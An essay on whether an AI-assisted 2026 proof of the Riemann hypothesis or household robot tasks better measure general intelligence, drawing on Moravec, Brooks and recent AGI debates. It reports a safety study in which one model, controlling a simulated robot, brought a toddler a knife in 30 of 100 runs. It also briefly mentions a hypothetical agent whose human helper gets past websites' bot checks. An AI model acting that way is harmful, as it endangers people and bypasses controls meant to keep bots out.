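# Is solving open mathematical problems a fair measure of general intelligence, compared with everyday physical tasks?

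## What is being compared, and what a fair measure would be

General intelligence is the ability to do well across many different kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an artificial intelligence (AI) system that has this ability at about human level or above. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with the company's language model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, until then the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Two months earlier the robot maker Figure had reported that its humanoid robots finished 56% of their trials at tidying, towel-folding and bed-making in 30 unfamiliar homes, according to Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026). Some people conclude from the proof that AGI has arrived or nearly arrived, while others conclude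 from the robots' results that it is not close. They disagree partly because definitions of general intelligence differ on which tasks count, and partly because people have different views of what a single achievement can show under any definition.

### The terms

An open research problem is a precisely stated mathematical question that no one has answered. The Riemann hypothesis was one from 1859, when Bernhard Riemann proposed it, until 2026. It concerns how prime numbers thin out as numbers get larger. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) gives the version that is easiest to understand: the number of primes up to n is what it would be if each number x had an independent 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, with an error no larger than about the square root of n. There are about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion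 numbers, and under the hypothesis the error is at most around a million, give or take a modest factor.

A proof is a series of steps that ends with the statement to be proved, where each step follows logically from definitions, assumptions or earlier results. For example, two odd numbers always add up to an even number, because they can be written as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, and their sum is 2(a + b + 1). Alpöge's proof is also a series of such steps, but it is 17 million lines long and written in the formal language of Lean, a program that checks every step. Checking a proof with Lean is a far stricter test than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing, as the mathematician Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. Lean does not check whether the formal statement is the one mathematicians meant, so people have to check that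 separately. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched the statement already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

An everyday physical task, such as folding a towel, is something most adults do without special training by perceiving, moving and handling things. Folding a towel can't be stated as exactly as a theorem, because towels differ, they start out crumpled in different ways, and what counts as folded is a matter of judgement.

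### Sign, sufficient, necessary

People who argue from these achievements often fail to distinguish between claims of very different strength. The modest claim is that an achievement is evidence of general intelligence, meaning that it raises the probability that the system has it. A much stronger claim is that the achievement is sufficient, so nothing without general intelligence could have managed it. Another claim is that the achievement is necessary, meaning that anything with general intelligence could manage it. If that is true, a system that fails lacks general intelligence.

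Here G means "the system has general intelligence" and A means the achievement. A is a sign of G when P(G | A) > P(G), or equivalently when P(A | G) > P(A | not G). The larger the ratio of P(A | G) to P(A | not G), the stronger the sign. A is sufficient for G when P(G | A) = 1, and necessary when P(A | G) = 1. If someone gives a system a one in five chance of being generally intelligent, and thinks a certain proof is four times as probable from a generally intelligent system as from any other, then seeing the proof should raise that chance to one in two. This is a large increase, but well short of the certainty that sufficiency requires.

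Hardly anyone would call proving an open theorem necessary for general intelligence, because almost no human has done it and such a definition would exclude most people. A machine's failure at research mathematics would therefore be weak evidence that it lacks general intelligence, while a success would be more informative. The reverse holds for making coffee, which nearly every adult can do, so people give little weight to a machine's success and cite its failure.

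Being able to make coffee is also not strictly necessary for general intelligence, because a person who cannot use their arms and legs cannot make it and lacks nothing in general intelligence. To be defensible, the requirement has to be that a system could make coffee if it had a working body. A failure then counts against the system's intelligence only if the tester can show that the body did not cause it.

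AI researchers have long called a task "AI-complete" if they believed that solving it would take general intelligence. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with "NP-complete", which describes a family of computational problems so closely related that a fast method for any one of them would yield a fast method for all. Erik Mueller extended the analogy in his 1987 dissertation on daydreaming, writing that a solution to one AI-complete problem would make it possible to solve the rest. Calling research mathematics AI-complete therefore implies that a machine able to do it also has the intelligence to translate novels and run a kitchen. The analogy is loose, because complexity theorists prove that NP-complete problems convert into one another, whereas the list of AI-complete tasks rested mostly on hunches.

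Those hunches have a poor record. *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (2016), which works out which space missions would need a general system, notes that human-level image recognition was on the list, but machines came to outdo people at it without AGI. Machine translation has left the list too, though that case is less clear because the language models that now translate well can also do many other things.

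Bongard problems are a more instructive case. The solver sees two sets of six simple line drawings and has to say what feature sets them apart. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes how Kharagorgiev got a neural network to handle them in 2018. He turned an open-ended search for the right idea into a choice from a fixed list of categories, which the networks of the day could already learn to make. The result was narrow AI, which *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) defines as AI whose intelligence is tied to a specific set of tasks, so that people typically have to do some reprogramming when the context or instructions change slightly.

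The Riemann proof does not obviously fit that pattern. Nobody swapped the problem for an easier one, and the match with Mathlib's statement is good evidence of that. But a famous open problem has already been formulated, in this case by Riemann. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* holds that formulating an equation is a different and far more complex problem than solving it. The proof is therefore better evidence than the Bongard result, but it is not evidence about every part of mathematical research.

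People have long complained that intelligence is redefined each time a machine passes a test, to keep the machine out. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) lists chess, flawless conversation and translation as abilities that were considered clear signs of intelligence until computers had them. It also gives an innocent explanation, that people revise the tests because they learn more about what intelligence is. Both probably happen. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the critic can say what the test left out, and whether they would have said so before the machine passed it.

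### What "fair" could mean

The word covers at least three requirements, and a test can meet one while failing another.

One requirement of a fair measure is validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users take it to measure. The Winograd Schema Challenge shows how a test can fall short of this. Its questions ask what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, such as what "it" means in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". A person answers from common knowledge of objects, and the designers hoped that a machine would need the same knowledge. Eduard Hovy asked them early on whether success at the challenge would, by itself, convince them that a system was intelligent. Dan Weld warned that researchers would find ways to game such a narrow test without making real progress. Systems later solved the challenge, but *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022),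 a survey whose first author had built one of the breakthrough systems, concludes that solving it is no surrogate for common-sense reasoning, "let alone for intelligence".

In 2013, Charles Ortiz suggested making the system explain its choice as a safeguard. Mathematics has something like that built in. A pronoun question has two possible answers, so a guesser gets half of them right, but nobody can guess their way through a proof that Lean accepts. An open problem is therefore about as valid as a test of theorem-proving ability can be, but whether it is also a valid measure of general intelligence is disputed.

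A fair measure also has to cover enough kinds of task, but "enough" is hard to define. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) presents this difficulty as a dilemma. If the test covers every possible task, nothing can pass, because it includes problems that no program can solve in all cases, such as the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running). If the tester restricts the tasks until a pass becomes possible, the result depends on that restriction and describes the system only relative to the chosen family of tasks. This seems right, but a test can still be useful, because "the range of things people do" is a usable family of tasks, if a vague one, and nobody expects people to solve the halting problem either. By that standard, proving a hundred theorems is still only one kind of task, and folding towels, making beds and tidying living rooms are nearly one kind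 too.

The requirement people most often overlook is that a score should mean the same thing for a person and a machine. If a woman proves a new theorem, we can safely assume that she can also make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, follow a joke and find her way home, because people who can prove theorems almost always can. Most of our confidence about the coffee comes from knowing that she is a person, since nearly all adults can make it. The proof is better evidence of her other mental abilities than of her ability to make coffee. We can't make either inference about a machine until someone has shown that its abilities occur together as they do in people, so the same proof is much weaker evidence of what else the machine can do.

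Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, doubts that different abilities go together in AI as they do in people. *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) quotes his view that human knowledge and problem-solving abilities are highly correlated and grow together from birth to adulthood, while AI does some things extremely well and fails badly at others, with no obvious way to tell which. Karpathy calls this unevenness "jagged". In Metz's example, a software engineer told several chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk. Such examples date quickly, and Metz reports that many of the weaknesses people pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 have gone. But the problem with inferring one AI ability from another doesn't depend on any single example.

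The scoring differs as well. A mathematician or a machine needs to find a proof only once, and failed attempts take time and money but don't count against the result. A household robot is scored by its success rate, which every failure lowers. Comparing "proved the Riemann hypothesis" with "56% of trials" therefore compares a best result with an average one. It also compares a test that almost no human could pass with one that almost every adult could.

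### Which AI?

"AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis but can't reliably make a bed" is mostly a remark about two different systems, though it sounds like a description of one system with oddly uneven abilities. Claude is a general language model, while Figure's robots run Helix 2.5, a model the company made for controlling robots.

Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, explains how the split came about. In 2022 researchers at Google used a language model to break a request into steps, such as fetching a rag to clean up a spill, but other software had to move the robot. The next year they took a language model that could also process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations to output a string of numbers for the gripper's position and rotation. Roboticists call this a vision-language-action model. According to *Large Multimodal Models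 for Direct Robot Control* (2026), general models have planned well but haven't reliably produced the movements, while specialised ones have produced movements but performed poorly on tasks and in places unlike those in their training.

The distinction between them became less clear in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general model. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it to choose every movement of a simulated two-armed robot on 42 tasks, without fine-tuning it for the purpose. It succeeded in only 22.48% of 2,100 trials, but that was a better average than any of the 40 specialised models on the benchmark's public board. However, the language models received a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the specialised models had not had. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded in only 0.88% of trials under the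 same arrangement, so the finding doesn't extend to language models in general.

Testing language models on physical tasks matters here because it lets us compare a single system's physical and mathematical abilities. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models steer a simulated humanoid through ten household and industrial tasks. The later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 scored episodes, and Claude Fable 5.2, from the same family of models that Alpöge used, succeeded in 43. Every model could walk the robot to its goal, and most could usually play a given melody on a toy piano, but none got a single item of laundry into the washing machine. The pilot study in *VICTR* (2026) likewise found that Astra was a capable planner held back by physical execution, though it tested only five attempts per task and condition.

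*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison. It tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, once as written hypotheticals and once in control of a simulated robot. In writing, the models nearly always behaved well. With the robot, they often misread their surroundings, and one of the smaller models, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so the 30% figure doesn't estimate how often this would happen in a real home. Still, the study shows a gap between writing and acting within the same model, which comparing Claude's proof with Figure's robots cannot show.

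### Three views

One view is that research mathematics shows general intelligence, because finding a proof that generations of experts missed takes abilities that should carry over to other work. Another is that ordinary physical competence is the better test. Supporters of this view cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa. A third view is that no single achievement of either kind measures generality, and only success across many different tasks could.

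## The case for mathematics: solving an open problem is a sign of general intelligence

People who take the autumn's proofs as a sign of general intelligence seldom argue from mathematics alone. The fullest version of their argument appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, nine months before the Riemann proof, and mathematics was only one part of it. The later results make that part much stronger.

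### How the evidence adds up

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, concluded that large language models already have general intelligence. They start from a common informal definition, on which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. They ask for breadth, meaning ability in several fields such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and for depth, meaning strong performance within each. They set no exact threshold because they think any would be arbitrary. Instead, they rely on clear cases such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it however well they calculate.

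Chen and colleagues then drop requirements for general intelligence that people don't meet either. Erika Johnson, who summarised the argument for the university, lists perfection, mastery of every subject and superhuman ability among them. People have false memories and know nothing about many subjects, yet nobody denies that they have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues think a language model's errors and gaps in knowledge don't rule out general intelligence either.

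Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest tier is passing the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In a study from March 2025, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The expert tier includes gold-medal results at olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier consists of revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people ever make. In February, Chen and colleagues argued that the best models had reached the first two tiers, but they made no such claim about the third.

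They draw their conclusion from this evidence in the same way that people judge one another. We infer that a new colleague understands something from what the colleague says and does, without looking inside their head, because understanding best explains that behavior. No single test settles the matter, but evidence accumulates. Suppose a system with a one in five chance of being generally intelligent passes three tests, each of which a generally intelligent system is twice as likely to pass as any other. The odds rise from 1:4 to 8:4, which is a chance of two in three. One test alone would have raised the chance only to one in three.

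This works only if the tests are independent. If having read most of the internet could explain all three passes, the second and third add little evidence to the first. Many items in the lower two tiers may have this problem, because people have written about them at length.

### What the autumn of 2026 changes

By the end of November it was much easier to claim the third tier. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It released 722 manuscripts on other open problems on 6 October, and the Riemann proof followed in November. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) could think of nothing remotely comparable in the history of mathematics. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) expects people to look back on that proof as the moment they realised AI had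 overtaken them in arguably the hardest mental work there is.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, dispute that it was a breakthrough. They argue that a proof has to be something people can share and follow, and above all has to give them understanding. The Riemann proof hasn't done that. But this standard concerns a result's value to mathematicians. Even a proof that gives no understanding can have been extremely hard to find, and that difficulty is the evidence that bears on the finder's intelligence.

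Even if we grant the breakthrough, it adds depth in one field but no breadth, and Chen and colleagues never made it a requirement. The proofs help their case mainly by weakening the rival explanation for the models' successes in the lower tiers, which is that language models are "stochastic parrots" that only recombine patterns from their training text. The models have now solved hundreds of new problems, although critics had inferred from this explanation that they would have to fail on truly new ones.

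However, these successes don't all belong to one system. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company NVIDIA, both said around the release of GPT-6 Astra that AGI had arrived, but neither defined the term. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a stronger internal model found the Navier–Stokes proof, while Astra helped formalize and check it. The strongest general models probably do converse, reason practically and prove theorems, but headlines about different systems aren't evidence that any one system does all three.

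### No answer to copy

An olympiad question is new in its details, but it resembles many older questions with published solutions. An open problem has no published solution, so a system that solves it can't have copied one.

Testing a machine on open problems partly answers an old objection, which the philosopher Tim Maudlin raised in the discussion under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosophy news site Daily Nous' report on the *Nature* article. A big enough table of stored replies could pass any typed test, but we would call the people who filled it in intelligent, not the table. If a machine proved the Riemann hypothesis, though, nobody could have stored the proof in advance, because nobody has one. Maudlin's conceptual point still holds, that the right output can't by itself guarantee intelligence. A table could contain the proof by luck, although luck would be a very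 implausible explanation if a machine did produce one.

Maudlin also thinks it matters how the machine came about. When a person gives a good answer, we already know it came from a normal human brain, and this properly affects what we conclude. We know something different about a system that a large team of engineers built to produce good answers. This seems right to me as a point about evidence, but it applies with less force to open problems than to conversation, because engineers can train a system to sound like a person far more easily than they can train it to find a proof that nobody has.

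Finding a long proof also takes abilities that look general. The prover has to choose intermediate results to aim for before knowing whether they are true or will help, state them abstractly enough to reuse, and give up a route that isn't working. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof probably exceed all the Lean code that people have ever written. Even if each line had only a one in a million chance of containing an error, the chance of writing them all without one would be about one in 24 million, so the system must have corrected many mistakes. But Lean detected these mistakes, and repairing a line that a checker has rejected is easier than noticing unprompted that a plan has gone wrong. The length of the proof is therefore better evidence of planning and abstraction than of self-criticism.

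An AI can have help with an open problem even when there is no answer to copy. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, notes that the Navier–Stokes solution built on an approach by the human mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and Häggström mentions Alpöge's patient and judicious prompting of Claude. Building on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach barely weakens the argument, since human mathematicians build on each other's approaches too. The prompting weakens it more, because some of the judgement may have been Alpöge's.

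Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, had already denied that proofs of open problems show that artificial general intelligence has arrived. They wrote before the autumn, about questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Some of those had stayed open because few people had tried them, and the mathematician Terence Tao had attributed the models' success mainly to quick search and recombination of known techniques. Obscurity can't explain the Riemann result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who grants that AI might earlier have been solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. The Riemann hypothesis, however, was the problem people had most often named in advance. Its fame still doesn't show how the system found the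 proof, and the system may still have recombined known techniques.

Yudkowsky's own conclusion is also narrower than a claim about general intelligence. He expects the methods to make AI very good at anything "you can definitely test". That includes a lot of programming and engineering, but it is much less clear whether it includes tidying a stranger's living room, where people have to judge the result.

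### Imitation and different processes

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Feser (2026) rejects the inference from performance to intelligence. Feser complains that "cognitive tasks" are usually just tasks that take intelligence, so defining intelligence by performance on them is circular. The definition is also too broad to separate intelligence from imitation, as "a yellowish metal" is too broad to separate gold from pyrite. For Feser, intelligence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, join them into propositions and reason logically from one to the next. Feser argues that computers lack this capacity because they process symbols by their physical form, not their meaning. A stage magician's tricks may become more convincing, but anyone who knows the methods knows that they aren't magic, and Feser thinks the same holds for AI.

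Chen and colleagues could avoid the circularity by listing the tasks they mean. The objection that a machine is only imitating is harder to answer, but if it is sound, it applies to anything a computer might do. A robot that kept house perfectly would be imitating too, so the objection gives no reason to prefer housework to mathematics as a measure. It also fits mathematics badly, because a machine that "pretends" to prove a theorem still produces a proof. That proof counts if general intelligence is the ability to do well across many tasks, but if general intelligence requires a grasp of meaning, no list of successes will settle the question.

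Quattrociocchi and colleagues distrust performance because the same behaviour can come from different processes, which may produce different behaviour on other tasks. In the 1960s, psychologists trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The birds could also sort new photographs, but this didn't show that they could reason flexibly about anything else. In a more recent comparison, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident verdicts.

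This is a good reason to be cautious about inferring one ability from another, and more proofs of the same kind won't remove it. Their claim that language models struggle with long chains of reasoning has held up less well. They also accuse Chen and colleagues of changing the meaning of AGI, which originally meant robust and flexible competence in a wide range of environments, including new ones.

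Other replies question the comparison with people. The blog post *Turing cycles* describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so its answer to the question in the *Nature* title is yes in one sense and no in another. In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, Vannacci regards human minds and language models as not directly comparable. Chen and colleagues could accept the description in *Turing cycles*, since they ask for breadth themselves. They would then have to say which abilities count, and they most want to leave out physical ones.

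### Whether intelligence needs a body

Chen and colleagues think that people treat a body as necessary for intelligence only when they are judging a machine. They imagine an alien without a body who talks to us by radio and a brain kept alive in a vat, and expect us to call both intelligent. They also cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who for much of his life interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, without any loss of intelligence. They conclude that motor abilities are separable from general intelligence.

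The imaginary cases assume very broad ability from the start. Chen and colleagues, for example, describe an entity that never moves but answers any question accurately. A system that proved theorems but told a man to walk to the garage when he needed to take his car there for repair would lack that breadth. The cases may show that general intelligence doesn't require a body, but they don't show that excellence in mathematics is enough.

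Will Conner, commenting at Daily Nous, doubts that the alien and Hawking examples show even that much. People may well call the alien intelligent, but the claim is about *general* intelligence, which could require more. He says serious critics ask for a body because a generally intelligent system has to get feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, not because they think human bodies are special. He adds that Hawking was nothing like a brain in a vat, since he was an embodied human who acted on his own initiative, with technical help.

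In the same discussion, Daniel Story points out a shift in the definition. Chen and colleagues first define AGI by the cognitive tasks that humans can do, but when critics mention tasks that involve movement, Chen and colleagues call it a bias to use humans as the standard. If controlling one's movements is a cognitive ability, then the alien lacks a core human cognitive ability and doesn't meet their definition. They could reply that controlling movement isn't cognitive, but choosing where to grip a crumpled towel seems to take perception and planning as well as muscle. This is the most damaging of the objections because it doesn't depend on any view about bodies, and it shows that the definition doesn't settle whether the disputed tasks count.

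Hawking's history weakens the example further. He was about 21 when doctors diagnosed his motor neurone disease, so he had spent his whole childhood walking and handling things. Perhaps a mind needs a working body to develop, but not afterwards.

Children who have never been able to move much are a better test of that suggestion. Spinal muscular atrophy is a genetic disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and without treatment children with the severe early form never sit up unaided. Doctors don't generally think it impairs intelligence, though it is hard to test a child who can barely move or speak. If the doctors are right, human intelligence can develop without crawling and grasping. But these children can see, hear and feel, and they can get other people to fetch and move things for them. They also have human brains, which evolved in animals that moved. Their case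 supports the claim that motor ability is separable from intelligence in people, but it is weak evidence about a machine that never had senses.

### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue for a similar conclusion without relying on Hawking or the alien. They use "embodiment" to mean presence in physical space, and "grounding" to mean what gives symbols meaning by tying them consistently to things outside the symbols. They argue that an agent would satisfy all five of the established definitions of intelligence they consider if it had motivation, could predict, understood causality, and learned from experience.

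To be motivated, an agent must rank some states of its surroundings above others. This ranking has to come from outside the symbols, but a person can supply it by setting a goal. Some theorists place survival at the root of intelligence, but Ma and Narayanan see it as one especially long and difficult goal. Prediction doesn't need grounding, since language models predict text very well from statistical patterns. To understand causes, an agent has to act and observe what changes, which it can do in any environment with consistent rules, including a digital one. To learn from experience, it needs feedback about which states are better and a method of reaching them. Programs that became superhuman at chess and Go by trial and error had both.

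Finding proofs with Lean fits this scheme fairly well. The theorem is the goal, and Lean accepts or rejects each attempt by rules the system can't change. Whether the symbols are grounded is less clear, because philosophers have never agreed whether numbers exist outside the symbols for them.

The argument shows that a system can have each property without a body, but not that it can have all four together. Ma and Narayanan try to fill this gap by imagining a language model that earns money on the internet, uses files as its memory and writes its own tools. A cooperative human transfers the money and gets past the checks that websites use to keep bots out. The model has to come up with all the ideas, but it still relies on the human's body for the steps that require one.

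Ma and Narayanan's conclusion also depends on which definition of intelligence we choose. One of their five, from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, measures an agent's ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments", which could include a kitchen. Ma and Narayanan describe intelligence as mastery of one's own environment when they answer the objection that only a body can give an agent a feel for physical things. On that view, an agent that exists only online needs no such feel. That is reasonable for intelligence of some kind, but an agent confined to one sort of environment is a poor example of *general* intelligence. They acknowledge that reading their terms differently could lead to other conclusions, and that sensing the world through a body may be the only practical way to learn physical intuition. So anyone who counts household tasks as part of general intelligence can accept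 most of their argument and still expect a machine to need a body.

### When it is fair to change the test

Aaronson is impatient with sceptics who keep adding requirements. In September 2026, after the Navier–Stokes result and before the Riemann proof, he recalled that twenty years earlier even his most sceptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI solved one of the Millennium Problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI had now solved one, and he complained of a "shell game" in which people insist that nobody ever doubted the latest feat, then name another that would really change their minds. Aaronson still unloads his own dishwasher, but he takes this to show that the transformation is uneven, not that it hasn't begun.

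The habit of redefining intelligence after each AI success is known as the AI effect. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's explanation that people do this to preserve what sets humans apart.

Aaronson is right that people who named a Millennium Problem as their test should change their minds somewhat. But the test was for whether to take the prospect of an AI takeover seriously. A system could be powerful enough to justify panic and still be very bad at many things people do, so no one has to call a system generally intelligent because it passes that test.

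Changing a test is legitimate when a critic can show how a system passed it without having the ability it was meant to detect, as happened with the Winograd schemas. We shouldn't change it just because a machine has passed or because we understand how the machine works. The replacement should also apply to people, so that a critic who demands flawless reliability from a machine has to explain why forgetful humans qualify as generally intelligent. It also helps to set the pass mark beforehand, as Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage did when they proposed ten very different tasks and agreed to count success at eight as strong evidence of generality.

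The same rules should apply to people who lower the standard for AGI. If AGI once meant flexible competence in unfamiliar surroundings, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues maintain, then anyone who now says it has been achieved because AI systems can prove theorems and pass exams also has to defend the change of meaning.

The AGI Society traces the coffee test, which Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested, at least as far back as a 2020 survey of proposed tests, when no AI system had come close to solving a Millennium Problem. Aaronson's complaint would be fair if sceptics had first thought of the test after the Riemann proof.

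## The case for physical tasks: ordinary competence is the harder test

The idea behind the coffee test is older than the test. Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, observed that the hardest tasks to automate were the ones people do most naturally, such as seeing, hearing and common-sense reasoning. By then, programs were in many ways better at calculus than most people experienced in it. Hans Moravec was a student at Stanford at the time, trying to get a cart with a television camera to find its own way across a room. Once it worked, the cart took about five hours to cross a large room, because the computer took a quarter of an hour to work out each metre, as Moravec recalls in *Robots That Rove* (1984).

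### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. People now call this Moravec's paradox. He explained it by evolution. Animals that saw or moved badly tended to die young, so natural selection has been improving those skills for hundreds of millions of years. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so selection has had little time to work on it. We are extremely good at seeing and do most of it unconsciously, so it feels easy to us. Moravec thought mathematics was "not all that intrinsically difficult", and that we find it hard because we are bad at it.

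If that is right, a proof is weaker evidence of general intelligence than it looks, because a fairly limited machine might manage abstract reasoning, and we overrate the achievement because few people can match it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks joked that early AI researchers took intelligence to be "the things that highly educated male scientists found challenging".

Moravec tried to quantify the difference, starting with the retina, which detects edges and movement as well as light. It does this at about a million points in the image, roughly ten times a second. A robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection (Moravec, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, 1998), so matching one retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion, operations per second. In *Mind Children*, he scaled this up by the number of neurons and got 10 trillion operations per second for the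 whole brain. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 100 trillion (Moravec, *Robot Predictions Evolution*, 2004).

Deliberate calculation is at the other extreme, because brains are badly organised for it. William Shanks spent several years calculating pi to 707 decimal places by hand. He published the result in 1873, and every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a computer passed a billion places within a few months. Moravec's *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) describes tens of billions of neurons working to process one digit a second. If someone could rewire them as 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, a brain would have been a million times faster than the early computers. Those computers looked powerful because people were comparing them with brains on a task that brains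 do badly.

Moravec (1991) wrote in *The Universal Robot* that the average computer of the day was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas of reasoning such as playing chess or proving theorems, and a million times less capable at perceiving the world and controlling movement in it.

These figures are rough, and Moravec himself called extrapolating from the retina to the whole brain risky. His former adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI, had already doubted that computing power was what researchers lacked. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level vision even on machines a billion times faster. The evidence since then supports his doubt. A single graphics card can now do about 100 trillion operations a second, roughly on Moravec's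 schedule, but household robots still fail at many chores. More power hasn't been enough, although it clearly helped, since robots began to drive long distances when their computers sped up in the 1990s.

Even Moravec, after whom the paradox is named, underestimated how hard housework would be for robots. He expected that between 2000 and 2010 the first general-purpose robots would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. His forecast for reasoning was more accurate. In 1991 he expected reasoning programs to be "quite superhuman" in about 40 years, and the Riemann proof came slightly sooner than that.

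The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has a different objection, that the paradox mainly describes what AI researchers find worth working on. Nobody studies tasks that are easy for both people and machines, and few study tasks that are hopeless for both. Researchers mostly study tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, so tasks that are hard for people would seem to be easy for machines, and vice versa, even if the two kinds of difficulty were unrelated. This is a good reason not to treat the paradox as a law that predicts what will be hard for machines next, but it doesn't narrow the gap between how well machines prove theorems and how well they fold towels.

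### What evolution spent its time on

Brooks, who built mobile robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drew a stronger conclusion from the same history. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) dates the first single cells to about 3.5 billion years ago, the first vertebrates to 550 million, humans in roughly their present form to 2.5 million, and writing to less than 5,000. By these dates, humans have existed for less than half a percent of the time since the first vertebrates. Brooks infers that language, expert knowledge and reason are "all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". He defines that essence as the ability to move around in changing surroundings and sense them well enough to survive and reproduce. Because this ability took up most of evolution's time, he takes it to be much the harder part of intelligence.

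This led him to the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system needs representations grounded in the physical world. Engineers should therefore connect a machine to the world through sensors and motors, make simple behaviours work, and add more complicated ones on top. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks argued that detailed internal models mostly get in the way, since a robot can look at the world itself, which is always up to date. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied directly in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991). He takes Brooks to be claiming that 97% of human activity needs no concepts, and that nobody will understand the other 3% correctly without first understanding the 97%.

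Brooks also criticized researchers who tried to show that a program was general by demonstrating that it could handle the most obscure case in its field, a habit he called "puzzlitis". Such cases seldom come up in practice, and building a system to solve them makes it more complicated and less robust. The same criticism applies to open problems such as the Riemann hypothesis, which is famous but doesn't come up in everyday physical tasks.

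Brooks himself gives another reading of the historical argument. Progress was fast once evolution had produced symbols, so perhaps symbols were the key invention and AI researchers can start there. He answers that mobile robots built around symbols performed worse than his own. That was a reasonable reply in 1990, but it shows only that symbols were a poor way to steer the robots of the time. Robotics has since gone largely in the direction he advised against. Google's gripper-controlling model and GPT-6 Astra were both language models before anyone used them to control a robot. Neither can do housework competently, but both are evidence against the idea that engineers have to build movement first.

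Time is also a doubtful measure of difficulty. Evolution wasn't working towards vision, and part of the delay had nothing to do with intelligence, such as the long wait in Moravec's own 1970s timeline for enough oxygen to support animals. We could instead count how often an ability has evolved. As Moravec points out, octopuses and squid developed large brains, high mobility and image-forming eyes independently of vertebrates, but only one species is known to prove theorems. By this measure, seeing and moving are easier than abstract reasoning. A single case is weak evidence, and the first species to develop technology may leave little room for another, but the same history supports either conclusion depending on whether we count years or independent origins.

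Even if Brooks is right about the difficulty, it doesn't follow that the skill is intelligence. The immune system took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, and no engineer could build one, yet people don't consider it generally intelligent. If we measured intelligence by long-evolved skills in perception and movement, many animals would outrank us. Hawks see better than people do, and gibbons climb far better. Supporters of physical tests don't believe that a gibbon is more intelligent than a person, so they must value something in household work besides the perception and coordination it takes.

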